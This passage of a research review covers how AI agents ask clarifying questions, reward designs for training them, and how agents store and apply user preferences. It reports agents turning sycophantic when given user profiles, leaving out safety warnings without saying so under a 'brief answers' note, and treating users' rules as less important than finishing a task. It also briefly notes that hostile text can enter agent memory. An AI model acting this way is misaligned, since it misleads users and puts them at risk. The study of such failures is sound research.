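Different instructions within a harness can also change how often an agent asks. In *LHAW*, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 80% of its attempts at office tasks when a prompt made it plan before acting, up from 73%. When it did ask, it asked an average of 2.5 questions, up from 1.8. It solved slightly fewer tasks with the planning prompt, about 37% compared with 40%.

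### Models from late 2026

Newer models still rarely ask clarifying questions in some settings. In *PersonaCUABench* (October 2026), GPT-6 Astra asked one in 23.0% of cases on information-finding tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11.8%. No other model exceeded 5%, although users left out more requirements on these tasks than on action tasks.

On the action tasks, agents asked in 78% of cases where the user wanted to review the work first, and in 16% of cases where the user told them to act. Most questions in the first group were only requests for confirmation. This suggests that agents readily ask when the user has invited questions, but it is weaker evidence about whether they notice missing information themselves.

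Asking about a missing requirement didn't reliably lead agents to meet it either. On information tasks, when an agent asked about an omitted requirement, it eventually met that requirement in 10 of 33 cases (30%). With the original requests, which included the same requirements, agents met them 61% of the time.

*iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, distinguishes between details that the agent could work out from the user's history and details that only the user knows. Only questions about the second kind are necessary. The best agent asked for 44.3% of the details that only the user knew. Depending on the agent, 60% to 77% of questions were necessary, so the agents asked too little overall and also asked some unnecessary questions.

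An agent can succeed at a task without asking for missing information. *EgoUseBench* (November 2026) tested agents that chose items on websites using images from the user's point of view. It reviewed 78 successful runs on tasks that called for clarification. In 69 of them, the agent selected the item while the request could still be read in at least two ways that led to different choices. The agent had received a clarifying answer in only three runs.

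### Questions and interruptions in real use

All of these experiments used prepared tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) instead analysed 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

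Only 13% of these stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. In 35%, the agent offered a choice between approaches, in 21% it sought test results or other diagnostic information, in 12% it asked for passwords or other access, and in 11% it asked for approval. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Only 5% of interruptions were to change the requirements.

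People interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, from about 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. A turn is one stretch of work in response to a message. People also became more willing to let the agent act without approving each step. They seem to have moved from checking every action in advance to watching and stepping in, which makes corrections more important. Anthropic cautions that Claude itself classified the data, that features of the product may affect how often the agent stops, and that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

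*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent dataset, gives less favorable results. It contains almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish them, with data up to September 2026. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. Once the agent had finished, users corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts.

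The two sources disagree about whether questions or interruptions are more common. Baumann and colleagues found the low rate of questions surprising and did not explain it. The developers they studied were early adopters who chose to share their work, and may differ from Claude Code users in general. The two studies may also have defined clarification differently.

Pushback after nearly half of prompts doesn't mean the agent should have asked a question that often. In some cases users are reporting that code doesn't work, and asking about their wishes would not have prevented the problem. Asking may also not be worthwhile when a mistake is easy to undo. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of actions to be irreversible in a separate sample from agents built on its models.

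## Training models to ask useful questions

Most of the agents in these tests went ahead without much of the information they needed. Part of the reason may be how developers train them.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters usually judge only the model's next message. Suppose one reply to Ruth's request confirms a booking for two at six o'clock, and another asks about the time and the number of guests. The question looks like a delay beside the seemingly finished booking, because the rater never sees the better booking that the question would have led to. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate that raters therefore favour complete answers that presume too much, and that models learn to give such answers. This explanation fits earlier research that linked this kind of training to fewer follow-up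 questions.

Their remedy is to judge a question only after the user has answered it and the model has replied again. Several simulated users, who mean different things by the same words, each answer the model's question. The question scores well if each of them then gets the answer they wanted. A direct answer that does equally well is preferred, which discourages needless questions. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024), an early step in the same direction, trained a model on those of its own questions that made an ideal, personalized response more likely. After two rounds of training, a judge preferred its responses to the original model's on 72% of tasks.

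### Looking further ahead

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer conversations. For each possible reply, a simulated user continues the conversation for a few turns, and the reply earns the average score of the conversations that follow it. The score of one conversation is

*R* = *S* − min(λ*n*, 1) + *E*,

where *S* measures how well the final result matches a reference solution, *n* is the amount of text the user has to read and write, λ sets the penalty for length, and *E* is a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was.

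In one of their examples, a user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model wrote one that also deleted punctuation and common words, which the user had not requested. Another reply asked about such choices before writing any code. A judge of helpfulness preferred the first reply, and a score for correct code gave both zero because the function was wrong and the second reply contained no code. Only the score that accounted for later turns clearly favoured the question.

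Wu and colleagues then tested CollabLLM, their trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, with 201 people hired online. Each person wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a creative piece with one of three assistants: the original model, the original model with a prompt that encouraged questions, or CollabLLM. The conversations lasted at least eight turns. Among people who used CollabLLM, 56.9% rated their document "very good", compared with 39.3% of those who used the original model. The CollabLLM users also finished 10.4% sooner.

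Users took the longest with the assistant that was only prompted to ask questions. CollabLLM's users took 15.6% less time, which implies that the prompt made people about 6% slower than having no prompt. One participant complained that the prompted assistant "asked me the same questions over and over." CollabLLM had some of the same problem, since another participant had to repeat information to it.

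Training also made the model ask when it didn't need to. CollabLLM had not trained on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions in that set and 28% of the clear ones, compared with 15% and 4% for GPT-4o.

### How CIGAsk rewards a question

CollabLLM gives each whole reply one score, based on the rest of the conversation. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) describes CIGAsk, which scores the user's answer to each question separately and adds a second reward for the decision to ask at all.

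The first reward is counterfactual information gain. It compares how likely the right answer is with the user's reply and without it:

CIG = log *P*(*y* | *h*, *q*, *u*) − log *P*(*y* | *h*, *q*).

Here *y* is the right answer, *h* is the conversation so far along with any document it concerns, *q* is the model's question and *u* is the user's reply. The logarithms are natural. *P* comes from a copy of the model that is kept frozen during training. CIGAsk limits the result to between −0.5 and 2, so that one exchange can't dominate, and then multiplies it by 0.3.

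This reward cannot teach a model that never asks, because it has no questions to score. The second reward therefore depends only on whether the model asked and whether the dataset labels the request as ambiguous:

| Request | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

Li and colleagues call this bonus asymmetric because a model earns nothing for not asking a question when the request is clear. A third reward, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the wording of the final answer matches that of the correct answer.

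In one of the training tasks, a user looks at a company's accounts for 2018 and 2019 and asks, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" The user means the figure at the end of 2019, which is 73,260. With prompting alone, the model asked, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeated the request, and the model answered 131,028, which was wrong. After training with CIGAsk, the model asked, "Which period are you asking about?" and gave the correct figure.

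Suppose the frozen model gives 73,260 a probability of 0.40 without any reply, 0.90 once it has the date, and 0.42 after the user repeats the request. (These probabilities are invented.) The table adds two attempts in which the model doesn't ask.

| Attempt | Reward for the reply | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Asks which period, answers correctly | 0.3 × ln(0.90 / 0.40) = 0.24 | 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 |
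| Asks for more context, answers wrongly | 0.3 × ln(0.42 / 0.40) = 0.01 | 0 + 0.3 = 0.3 |
| Doesn't ask, guesses correctly | none | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 |
| Doesn't ask, guesses wrongly | none | 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 |

The vague question earns the full bonus for asking, so only the other rewards show that it is a poor question. A lucky guess scores lower than a good question but higher than a useless one. During training, the model makes five attempts at each request, and the better ones become more likely. CIGAsk rescales the two columns separately before combining them. The first column applies only to the question, so the model can learn that its question was good even if it later made a mistake.

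### What CIGAsk achieved

The main test was PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text, of which roughly 16% are ambiguous. The trained model was Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o played the user and was given the user's intended meaning. The accuracy score is F1, which is 1 when the answer's words match the right answer exactly. The first three rows show prompting methods, the fourth shows a model fine-tuned on example conversations, and the rest show that model after reinforcement learning.

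| Method | F1 | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer at once | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Always ask first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Choose each time (ReAct) | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Reward for final answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Final answer and CIG | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Final answer and bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
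| CIGAsk (all three) | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The prompted model that could choose whether to ask did so more often for clear requests than for ambiguous ones. The fine-tuned model never asked, although its training examples contained clarifying questions. Rewarding good final answers barely changed this, even though a question could have led to a better answer. The model learned to ask mostly because of the bonus, and CIG made the exchanges more useful.

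CIGAsk still asked too much. It asked on 26% of clear requests, which are much more common in PACIFIC than ambiguous ones. If the test set has the same mix as the whole dataset, about 61% of the requests on which the model asked something were already clear. When Li and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B in the same way, it asked on 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones, with an F1 of 0.774, so these rewards do not necessarily make a model ask too much.

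The earlier method SGP had a reported F1 of 0.726 on that model. Another, ACT, had a reported F1 of 0.681 on Zephyr-7B, compared with 0.709 for CIGAsk. These comparisons are approximate because the earlier methods used their own test procedures. Li and colleagues also retrained Qwen2.5-7B on two other datasets. Compared with fine-tuning alone, F1 rose from 0.638 to 0.724 on Abg-CoQA, and the share of exactly correct answers rose from 10.9% to 51.1% on AmbigNQ, a set of mostly ambiguous general-knowledge questions.

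The smaller differences may be partly chance, because each result comes from a single training run. Reducing the bonus from 0.3 to 0.1 lowered F1 to 0.702, which is below the 0.736 reached with no bonus. A bonus of 0.5 gave 0.703. It is hard to see why a small bonus would be worse than none, so separate runs may differ by several points by chance. The increase in how often the model asked about ambiguous requests, from 17.1% to 87.3%, is too large to explain this way.

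The results also depended on which model simulated the user. A 7-billion-parameter model worked nearly as well as GPT-4o, but with a 3-billion-parameter simulator, the trained model's rate of questions on ambiguous requests fell to 46.2%. The researchers checked eight conversations by hand and found that the smaller simulator's replies matched the user's intention only once. For example, when asked which period the user meant, it answered fiscal year 2019 instead of the first to the second quarter. Such replies make good questions seem unhelpful, so the trained model learns to stop asking them.

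### Questions that users can answer

PACIFIC's ambiguous questions usually lack one detail, such as a year. A bug report may lack several, and its writer may not know all of them. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters, to choose questions for this situation. It asks them all at once, before a separate agent starts to repair the code.

They first measured which missing information does the most harm. GPT-5 rewrote real bug reports to leave out certain kinds of information, and the agent's success rate on 700 of these fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Details of the error, such as a message or a record of where the program crashed, were the best predictor of success, though the estimates for different kinds overlapped. (The paper adds that the most valuable kind is not the one most often missing. But its text and its table disagree about which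 kind that is, and in the table it is error details.)

CLARITI's reward is the average of four scores:

*r* = ¼ (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + *r*₄).

The first is the share of questions whose answers are not already in the report. The second is lower when questions resemble one another or would suit almost any bug. The third is the share of questions the user can answer. The fourth gives more weight to the kinds of information that had predicted success. A set of questions that fails an early check gets no reward, which stops the model from scoring well by asking for information the user has already given.

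A language model determines what a user can answer by checking whether the original, complete report contains the information. Someone who reports a bug can usually share an error message but probably can't say what order the program's internal components run in.

The researchers tested CLARITI on 250 incomplete reports, with GPT-5 supplying answers from the complete versions.

| Questions from | Bugs fixed | Questions per report |
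|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but with the complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI beat GPT-5 by only three bugs, so the two did about equally well, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. It devoted 26.4% of its questions to error details, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5. Only about 37% of each model's questions were ones the user could answer and hadn't already answered, so CLARITI wasted less of the user's time mainly by asking fewer questions.

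The answerability score still mattered in training. Without it, the agent fixed only 24.4% of the bugs, hardly more than when it asked no questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that unanswerable questions clutter the agent's prompt and do harm.

CLARITI's reward uses the four scores as a substitute for testing whether a question led to a working repair. Running the agent for up to 30 steps after every set of questions would have taken too much compute, and a failed repair would not have shown which question was at fault. The scores' value depends on how well the earlier measurements apply to new bugs.

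### Information that changes the result

*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues against rewards based on information alone, because a question can reveal a lot about a user without helping the agent. In its example, two flights have the same airline but different arrival times. Asking which airline the user prefers doesn't help the agent choose between them, but asking when the user has to arrive may settle the choice.

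In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of customer-service agents. The reward for asking was the rise in the log-likelihood of the user's true goal, averaged over the words of a written description of that goal, and the reward for not asking was zero. The simulated user had to be strict, because volunteering its goal in response to any question would have rewarded vague questions too. Across five agents, the small model raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3% while asking 1.2 questions per task.

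That reward can give credit for learning the user's favourite airline if it is part of the written goal, even when knowing it makes no difference. CIGAsk's reward has this problem less because it tracks the probability of the right answer. But it measures how useful a reply is to the frozen model, and the model in training might use the same reply better or worse.

CLEAT measures what the agent actually gains. Its residual query value is

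*g*(*h*, *z*) = *Q*(*h*, *z*) − *V*(*h*),

where *Q* is the agent's expected score if it first asks about *z*, and *V* is its expected score if it carries on as it normally would, perhaps with questions of its own. Suppose an agent must predict a coin toss and can ask either how the coin landed or which of eight colours the user likes best. The colour provides three bits of information and the toss only one. But knowing the colour leaves the chance of a correct prediction at 50%, so its value is 0, while knowing the toss raises it to 100%, a value of 0.5. For an agent that ignored the reply, both questions would be worth nothing.

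To estimate this value, the researchers stop a conversation at one point and continue it five times with the same simulated user. In two continuations, the agent proceeds as usual. In the other three, it first asks about one of two missing details. The researchers use the difference in average score to train a second, smaller model to predict which questions will help, and they use the individual results to train the agent. They keep training both together because the agent may no longer need some questions as it gets better at a task. In use, the agent asks a question only if the smaller model predicts a positive value for it.

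The IN3 test contains both vague and complete instructions. The table shows how often a model correctly decided whether to ask and, for vague instructions, what share of the missing details it recovered, weighted by importance. All the methods used Qwen3-4B, and the researchers adapted the earlier methods to it themselves.

| Method | Correct decision | Details recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 65.7% | 54.3% |
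| Information gain reward | 66.7% | 53.7% |
| CollabLLM | 67.9% | 56.4% |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 77.5% | 63.2% |
| CLEAT | 84.0% | 67.6% |

CLEAT asked a question on 85.6% of the vague instructions. It recovered more details than plain fine-tuning, but this lead is uncertain because results varied across three training runs by about as much as the gap between the two methods. CLEAT still missed about a third of the details it needed.

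In a more direct comparison of the two measures, the researchers used estimated information gain instead of predicted value to choose which questions the agent would try during training. Scores fell in all six settings tested, by 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points.

AskMind is a set of questions with missing information. CLEAT answered 48.4% of them correctly but obtained all the missing information in only 34.9% of cases, so, like other agents, it sometimes answered correctly without having all of it.

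### What a known right answer excludes

Calculating any of these rewards requires knowing what the user wanted. CIGAsk needs the right answer and a label for whether the request is ambiguous. The information gain reward needs the user's goal in writing, and CollabLLM needs a reference solution. CLARITI doesn't need a working repair, but it does need the complete bug report. CLEAT needs a way to score the result and a user who can go through the same conversation five times with the same goal, which a real person can't do.

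Ordinary conversations rarely come with ambiguity labels or a record of the right answer. A developer could collect thousands of requests like Ruth's and be unable to calculate CIG for any of them, because nobody wrote down "three people, half past seven" beforehand. Li and colleagues suggest that a model's own uncertainty could replace the ambiguity labels, but they have no substitute for the right answer. Researchers can avoid the problem by inventing users with fixed wishes, but real people may behave differently.

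The requirement is harder to meet when the user has not yet decided. If Ruth has no time in mind, her reply cannot make the right answer more likely, because there isn't one yet. A question might also change her mind. Suppose a simulated Ruth's file lists "indoors" as her preference, and the agent mentions that the restaurant has a garden. If she then chooses the garden, her choice counts as an error under the reward, though a real Ruth might be delighted.

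CLARITI has a similar limitation. It counts a question about useful information as unanswerable if the original report left that information out, even when the user knows it.

CollabLLM scored its writing tasks by comparing the final text with a published article, so a simulated user who came up with a better structure during the conversation would have lowered the score. Only the engagement rating could have offset this. Yet one real participant praised the assistant for "making you think of things you never thought of."

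## Preference memory over long use

After a few months, an agent that asks useful questions may hold hundreds of notes about one person. MemPrompt kept every correction, and PAHF revised its notes when preferences changed, but neither learned from the user what was worth remembering.

### Learning what to write down

In *AdaMem*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2026) tried to teach an agent what to remember through feedback. They assume that the importance of information depends on the situation. For example, a user may want a record of a manager's final decisions, a colleague's technical conclusions and a partner's emotional reactions, even when all three are talking about the same project.

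AdaMem therefore keeps a short written rule, called a Memory Policy, for each of these people. When a batch of conversation *C*ᵢ is ready, a language model *E* extracts the notes

*M*ᵢ = *E*(*C*ᵢ, *P*),

where *P* is the policy that applies. Mem0, the existing memory system that AdaMem builds on, does the same without *P*. At intervals, a model *U* rewrites the policy:

*P*ⱼ₊₁ = *U*(*P*ⱼ, *H*ⱼ),

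where *H*ⱼ is the record of exchanges since the last revision. The model's weights stay the same, and a person can read the policy.

The main test uses five invented stories, each covering ten weeks and six recurring people. Every week has ten conversations. They mix facts the user wants kept with planned distractors, which are facts on the same topics that the user doesn't want kept. The agent then answers ten questions about the facts the user wants kept. The user confirms each right answer and corrects each wrong one, and AdaMem updates its policies.

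Suppose the agent can't say which launch date the manager chose. The user supplies the date in both versions of the test. With explicit feedback, the user also says that they care about the manager's final decisions, while with implicit feedback the agent has to infer this from the pattern of questions.

| Model writing the notes | Feedback | Correct with Mem0 | Correct with AdaMem | Notes kept by Mem0 | Notes kept by AdaMem |
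|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Explicit | 76.2% | 85.2% | 430 | 371 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Implicit | 80.2% | 82.0% | 407 | 380 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | Explicit | 80.4% | 84.8% | 378 | 352 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | Implicit | 83.2% | 85.4% | 391 | 355 |

On average, AdaMem raised accuracy from 80.0% to 84.35% and kept 9% fewer notes. The real benefit is probably smaller, because when Chen and colleagues repeated the condition in the first row with 20 new stories, the gain fell from 9 points to 1.45 (95% confidence interval −0.35 to 3.25). Scored by a second judge, the gain was 1.55 points, with an interval that narrowly excluded zero.

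With explicit feedback, agreement between the policies DeepSeek learned and the preferences written into the stories rose from 53.3% in the first week to 95.0% in the tenth. With implicit feedback, it reached only 63.3%, and more of the substantive revisions moved away from the user's preference (46.1%) than towards it (37.1%).

Yet the much better policy hardly changed what the agent wrote down. Although the policy described what to keep almost perfectly, the agent left out only 20.1% of the distractors with explicit feedback and 18.1% with implicit feedback, compared with about 10% for Mem0. It did get better at keeping wanted facts, retaining over 92% of them in both versions.

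The clutter did some harm, since 35% of the notes AdaMem retrieved for a question concerned the wrong person. But a model that read every conversation in full answered 96.8% of the questions correctly, slightly more than one given only the wanted facts (96.2%). The model could evidently handle ten weeks of conversation, though rereading all of it for each question takes a lot of compute. The questions covered only facts the user had wanted kept, so AdaMem never lost points for discarding something that mattered later. For example, Ruth may not care about her sister's new diet until she has to choose a restaurant for her.

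### Preferences that agents remember but don't use

A good note about a user's preference helps only if the agent follows it. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do this, using 3,000 pairs of a preference and a later request. For example, someone who has said they don't like jazz might ask for recommendations in New Orleans. The requests were chosen so that a generic answer would probably go against the preference, and unrelated conversation separated the two. After ten turns, about 3,000 tokens, most models followed the preference less than 10% of the time.

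These models date from 2024, and they often had the information but didn't use it without a reminder. On restaurant requests, a one-sentence reminder to consider the user's preferences raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 7% to 91%. After 300 turns, the reminder no longer helped Gemini, but it raised the score of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, from 14% to 98%.

Newer models still have this problem. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and found that they followed preferences less well as the history grew longer and as users expressed themselves less directly. The study also explains why multiple-choice tests can overstate models' ability. If a user dislikes something, the three wrong options all contain it, so a model can pick the odd one out without knowing the preference.

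*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied corrections that people had given to coding agents, such as a request to clean up temporary files before finishing. It used 19 tasks built from real cases to check whether six models followed 29 earlier preferences.

| What the agent received | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 31.6% |
| Notes retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| All the stored rules | 55.0% |
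| Only the relevant rules | 54.0% |
| Relevant rules, with checks on the work | 70.1% |

Selecting only the relevant rules made no difference, so irrelevant rules were not the main problem here. Agents sometimes repeated a rule in their plan but did not follow it, or treated it as less important than finishing the task. Checking the work against the rule helped most. In a larger test with simulated users, GPT-5.6 Sol violated 93.0% of applicable preferences with Mem0 and 39.2% with TellOnce, which turns corrections into rules and, where possible, automatic checks. Its task scores were about the same with both.

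A similarity search can also miss a relevant note. In an example from *Keep It InMind* (2026), a user mentions owning a cat and asks weeks later whether lilies would make a good centrepiece. Many lilies are toxic to cats, but the user doesn't mention this in either message.

People also reveal many preferences without stating them. In *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 42 people logged their daily lives for 28 to 44 days and answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences. The best of 54 models predicted 55.0% of the answers from the full log, compared with 25% for guessing. With a description of the person and a deliberately vague summary of the survey answers, the best score was 73.2%. About half of the logged events were synthetic, and some of these contained planted clues to the answers, so scores might be lower on genuine logs.

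### Notes applied where they don't belong

Agents also apply remembered preferences where they don't belong. A user who likes jokes and emojis in everyday chat presumably doesn't want them in a letter to a court clerk. In *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026), models wrote 39 kinds of formal message for ten invented users, each with five style preferences. One loan application addressed the loan officer as "Financial Wizard". The models could recall every preference when asked, but GPT-5.2 applied unsuitable ones 41% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 53%, and Gemini 3 Pro 86%.

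The paper argues that models that apply suitable preferences more often also apply unsuitable ones more often. That isn't true of the strongest models it tested, since GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro applied suitable preferences about equally often (87% and 89%). Telling Gemini to leave out unsuitable preferences also reduced its misuse rate from 86% to 13%, while its use of suitable ones fell by only four percentage points.

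An instruction helps less when the agent has to infer from context that a preference doesn't apply. For example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm might ask for something to fall asleep to. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) found that people recognized an irrelevant preference 86% of the time. GPT-5 did so 12% of the time, and the best of the four models tested reached 38%, although the prompt told them all to judge whether each preference applied.

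*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested newer models on 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair had the same preference and request, but the preference should have guided the answer in only one. Claude Opus 5 chose the right reply from four options for both situations in 66.4% of pairs, but wrote appropriate answers for both in only 9.3%. The eight models scored between 3.6% and 18.3% when writing their own answers, and a stricter prompt raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 17.9% to 26.8%.

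In one pair of situations, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. In the second, the user has only enough credit for the self-serve urn. Opus 5 advised skipping the urn and getting coffee elsewhere later. This counted as a failure, though such a user might well agree with the advice. Lu and colleagues also excluded answers that covered both possibilities, though a real user might find them helpful. The low scores may therefore exaggerate the problem. Still, the models used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs, so they rarely set it aside when circumstances changed.

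Agents can also apply one user's preference to somebody else or to a shared decision, as *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes. For example, Ruth's agent might choose the restaurant for a colleague's leaving party based only on Ruth's tastes.

Misuse of a remembered preference is hardest to notice when the agent leaves something out. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) gave five models 100 everyday questions on topics such as health, money and safety, along with a few remembered facts about the user. Adding the note "Prefers short, simple answers" made every model more likely to omit information that could change the user's decision or protect them. The rate rose from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the most affected model, and from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna, the least affected. Between 78% and 96% of these incomplete answers did not indicate that anything was missing.

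A short answer can still be complete. When a user with an attached garage asked where to run a generator, Gemini included a safety warning in 23 words. The user who once asked for brevity almost certainly didn't mean to give up such warnings. In a harder version of the test, a one-line instruction never to omit critical information mostly led models to disclose that they had left something out. Having the model list the essential points before it received the user's profile restored more of the content for four of the five models.

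### Agreeing with the user

Notes can also make a model more sycophantic, meaning more prone to excessive agreement or flattery. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 college students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending 90 messages each on average. They then generated personal advice with and without information from these conversations, and had another model judge whether the advice was overly agreeable. Profiles based on the conversations raised agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

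Users are sometimes right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, counted agreement as inappropriate only when a model failed to challenge a claim that called for it. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement, each tailored to an invented user, and tested 14 models. Putting that user's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

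Another user's profile made little difference, so the effect came from the match between profile and message. When 32,000 tokens of unrelated technical conversation separated the profile from the message, adding the profile raised the rate by only 3.9 points. The study supports Jain and colleagues' main finding with a stricter measure, but its messages were written to provoke the problem, so they don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use.

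The way a memory system writes notes can greatly affect how often a model adopts a user's mistakes. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, then asked models a related question. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without the history switched to the user's wrong answer. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time after reading the whole conversation. With notes extracted from the same conversation, it switched 41.2% of the time using Mem0, 34.3% using MemOS and 18.1% using Zep. On science questions, the rate stayed below 4% with all three systems.

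The researchers' main explanation is that the systems stored the user's claim but lost the assistant's correction. Mem0's rate on moral questions was 43.7% when the assistant had supported the user's claim and 42.1% when it had challenged it. The rate fell to 6.9% when the user had accepted the correction, presumably because the change of mind came from the user and so went into the notes. Relying on the user's words also helped when the user had been right, as the notes then led the model to correct 72% to 87% of its initially wrong answers to moral questions.

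Including the assistant's side of the conversation when extracting notes reduced the problem, as did storing a summary of the exchange instead of isolated claims. Both changes preserve the context of what the user said, and AdaMem's policies could also be written to preserve it.

### What users can see and control

In late 2025, ChatGPT kept a list of saved memories, which users could read and delete one by one, and could also use past chats that were not on the list. Claude kept a written summary of past conversations that users could read and edit. Both products let users turn memory off or have a chat that would not be remembered. Jain and colleagues note that, besides conversations, Google's Gemini can use a person's web search history, and Meta's assistant uses activity on Facebook and Instagram.

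Letting users read the notes helps most when the notes are false. Users may find preferences they never expressed, because some memory systems record the assistant's own suggestions. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* compared users who accepted a suggestion implicitly with users who didn't take it up. Of the notes LangMem stored, 79% treated the suggestion as a general preference after implicit acceptance, and 77% did when the user hadn't taken it up. The other two systems, Mem0 and MemOS, rarely did this after implicit acceptance. Hostile text can also enter memory if an agent takes notes on what it reads.

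Editing notes helps less with the failures described above, where the note is often true and the agent misuses it. Someone who likes short answers has no reason to delete a note recording that preference, and can't see the warnings the agent left out because of it. People also may not check their notes very often. The students in Jain and colleagues' study could remove any exchange they wanted to keep out of the research, but only six did, removing 14 exchanges in total. But the students knew that researchers were collecting their messages, and may have been careful about what they typed.

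Stored preferences also raise privacy questions, even when nobody outside the company gains access to them. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) treats bringing up private information in the wrong setting as a form of over-personalization, and Yoon and colleagues cite earlier work in which models recalled sensitive facts that had nothing to do with the task. The problem is more serious when an agent writes to other people on the user's behalf. If Ruth has told her agent about a medical condition, the agent might mention it to a restaurant that only needed to know she can't eat shellfish.

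The Human Context Protocol (HCP), a project of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, would let people carry their preferences from one assistant to another. An assistant such as ChatGPT would connect to an HCP server, which would connect to whatever system stores the user's information. The server provides three tools, for defining the format of the preferences, searching them, and updating them. Neither the assistant nor the memory system depends on how the other works, so a user could change assistants and keep their stored preferences.

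The lab wants users to control this store and share parts of it according to role, consent and purpose. Ruth could then let a booking agent search her seating preferences but not her health records. HCP specifies how assistants get access to preferences, but each assistant would still have to judge when a preference applies. A false note would reach every assistant Ruth connected, although she might have to correct it only once.

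## Simulated users, real users and authentic intentions

In most experiments on recovering intentions, researchers write down the "true" intention before the agent interacts with the user. The intention was a hidden product attribute in Yang and colleagues' shop, a persona in PAHF's household and a deleted phrase in *LHAW*. Fixing the intention in advance makes scoring possible, but a high score shows only that the agent recovered what the researchers had written.

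Researchers simulate users partly because collecting real users' preferences takes a long time. *PowerLens* (2026) describes an agent that saves battery power by adjusting 18 phone settings. To test it, the researchers needed to know which values five users would want in 144 situations each. They estimated that a person would need 15 minutes per situation, or 180 hours for all five users. (The paper gives 180 hours for each user, but its figures imply 36.) They instead had GPT-5.4 write the preferences of five invented users. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), a model plans 10 to 14 sessions in an invented person's life, including which preferences the person should reveal in each one.

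How much this matters depends partly on how closely invented users behave like real ones.

### The same tasks with people

Two studies from 2026 replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench with people. τ-bench tests customer-service agents on 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The customer receives a written goal, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and a program checks whether the agent left the company's database in the right state.

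*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on all 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. The table compares messages from one of these models, GPT-4o, with those of real customers.

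| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

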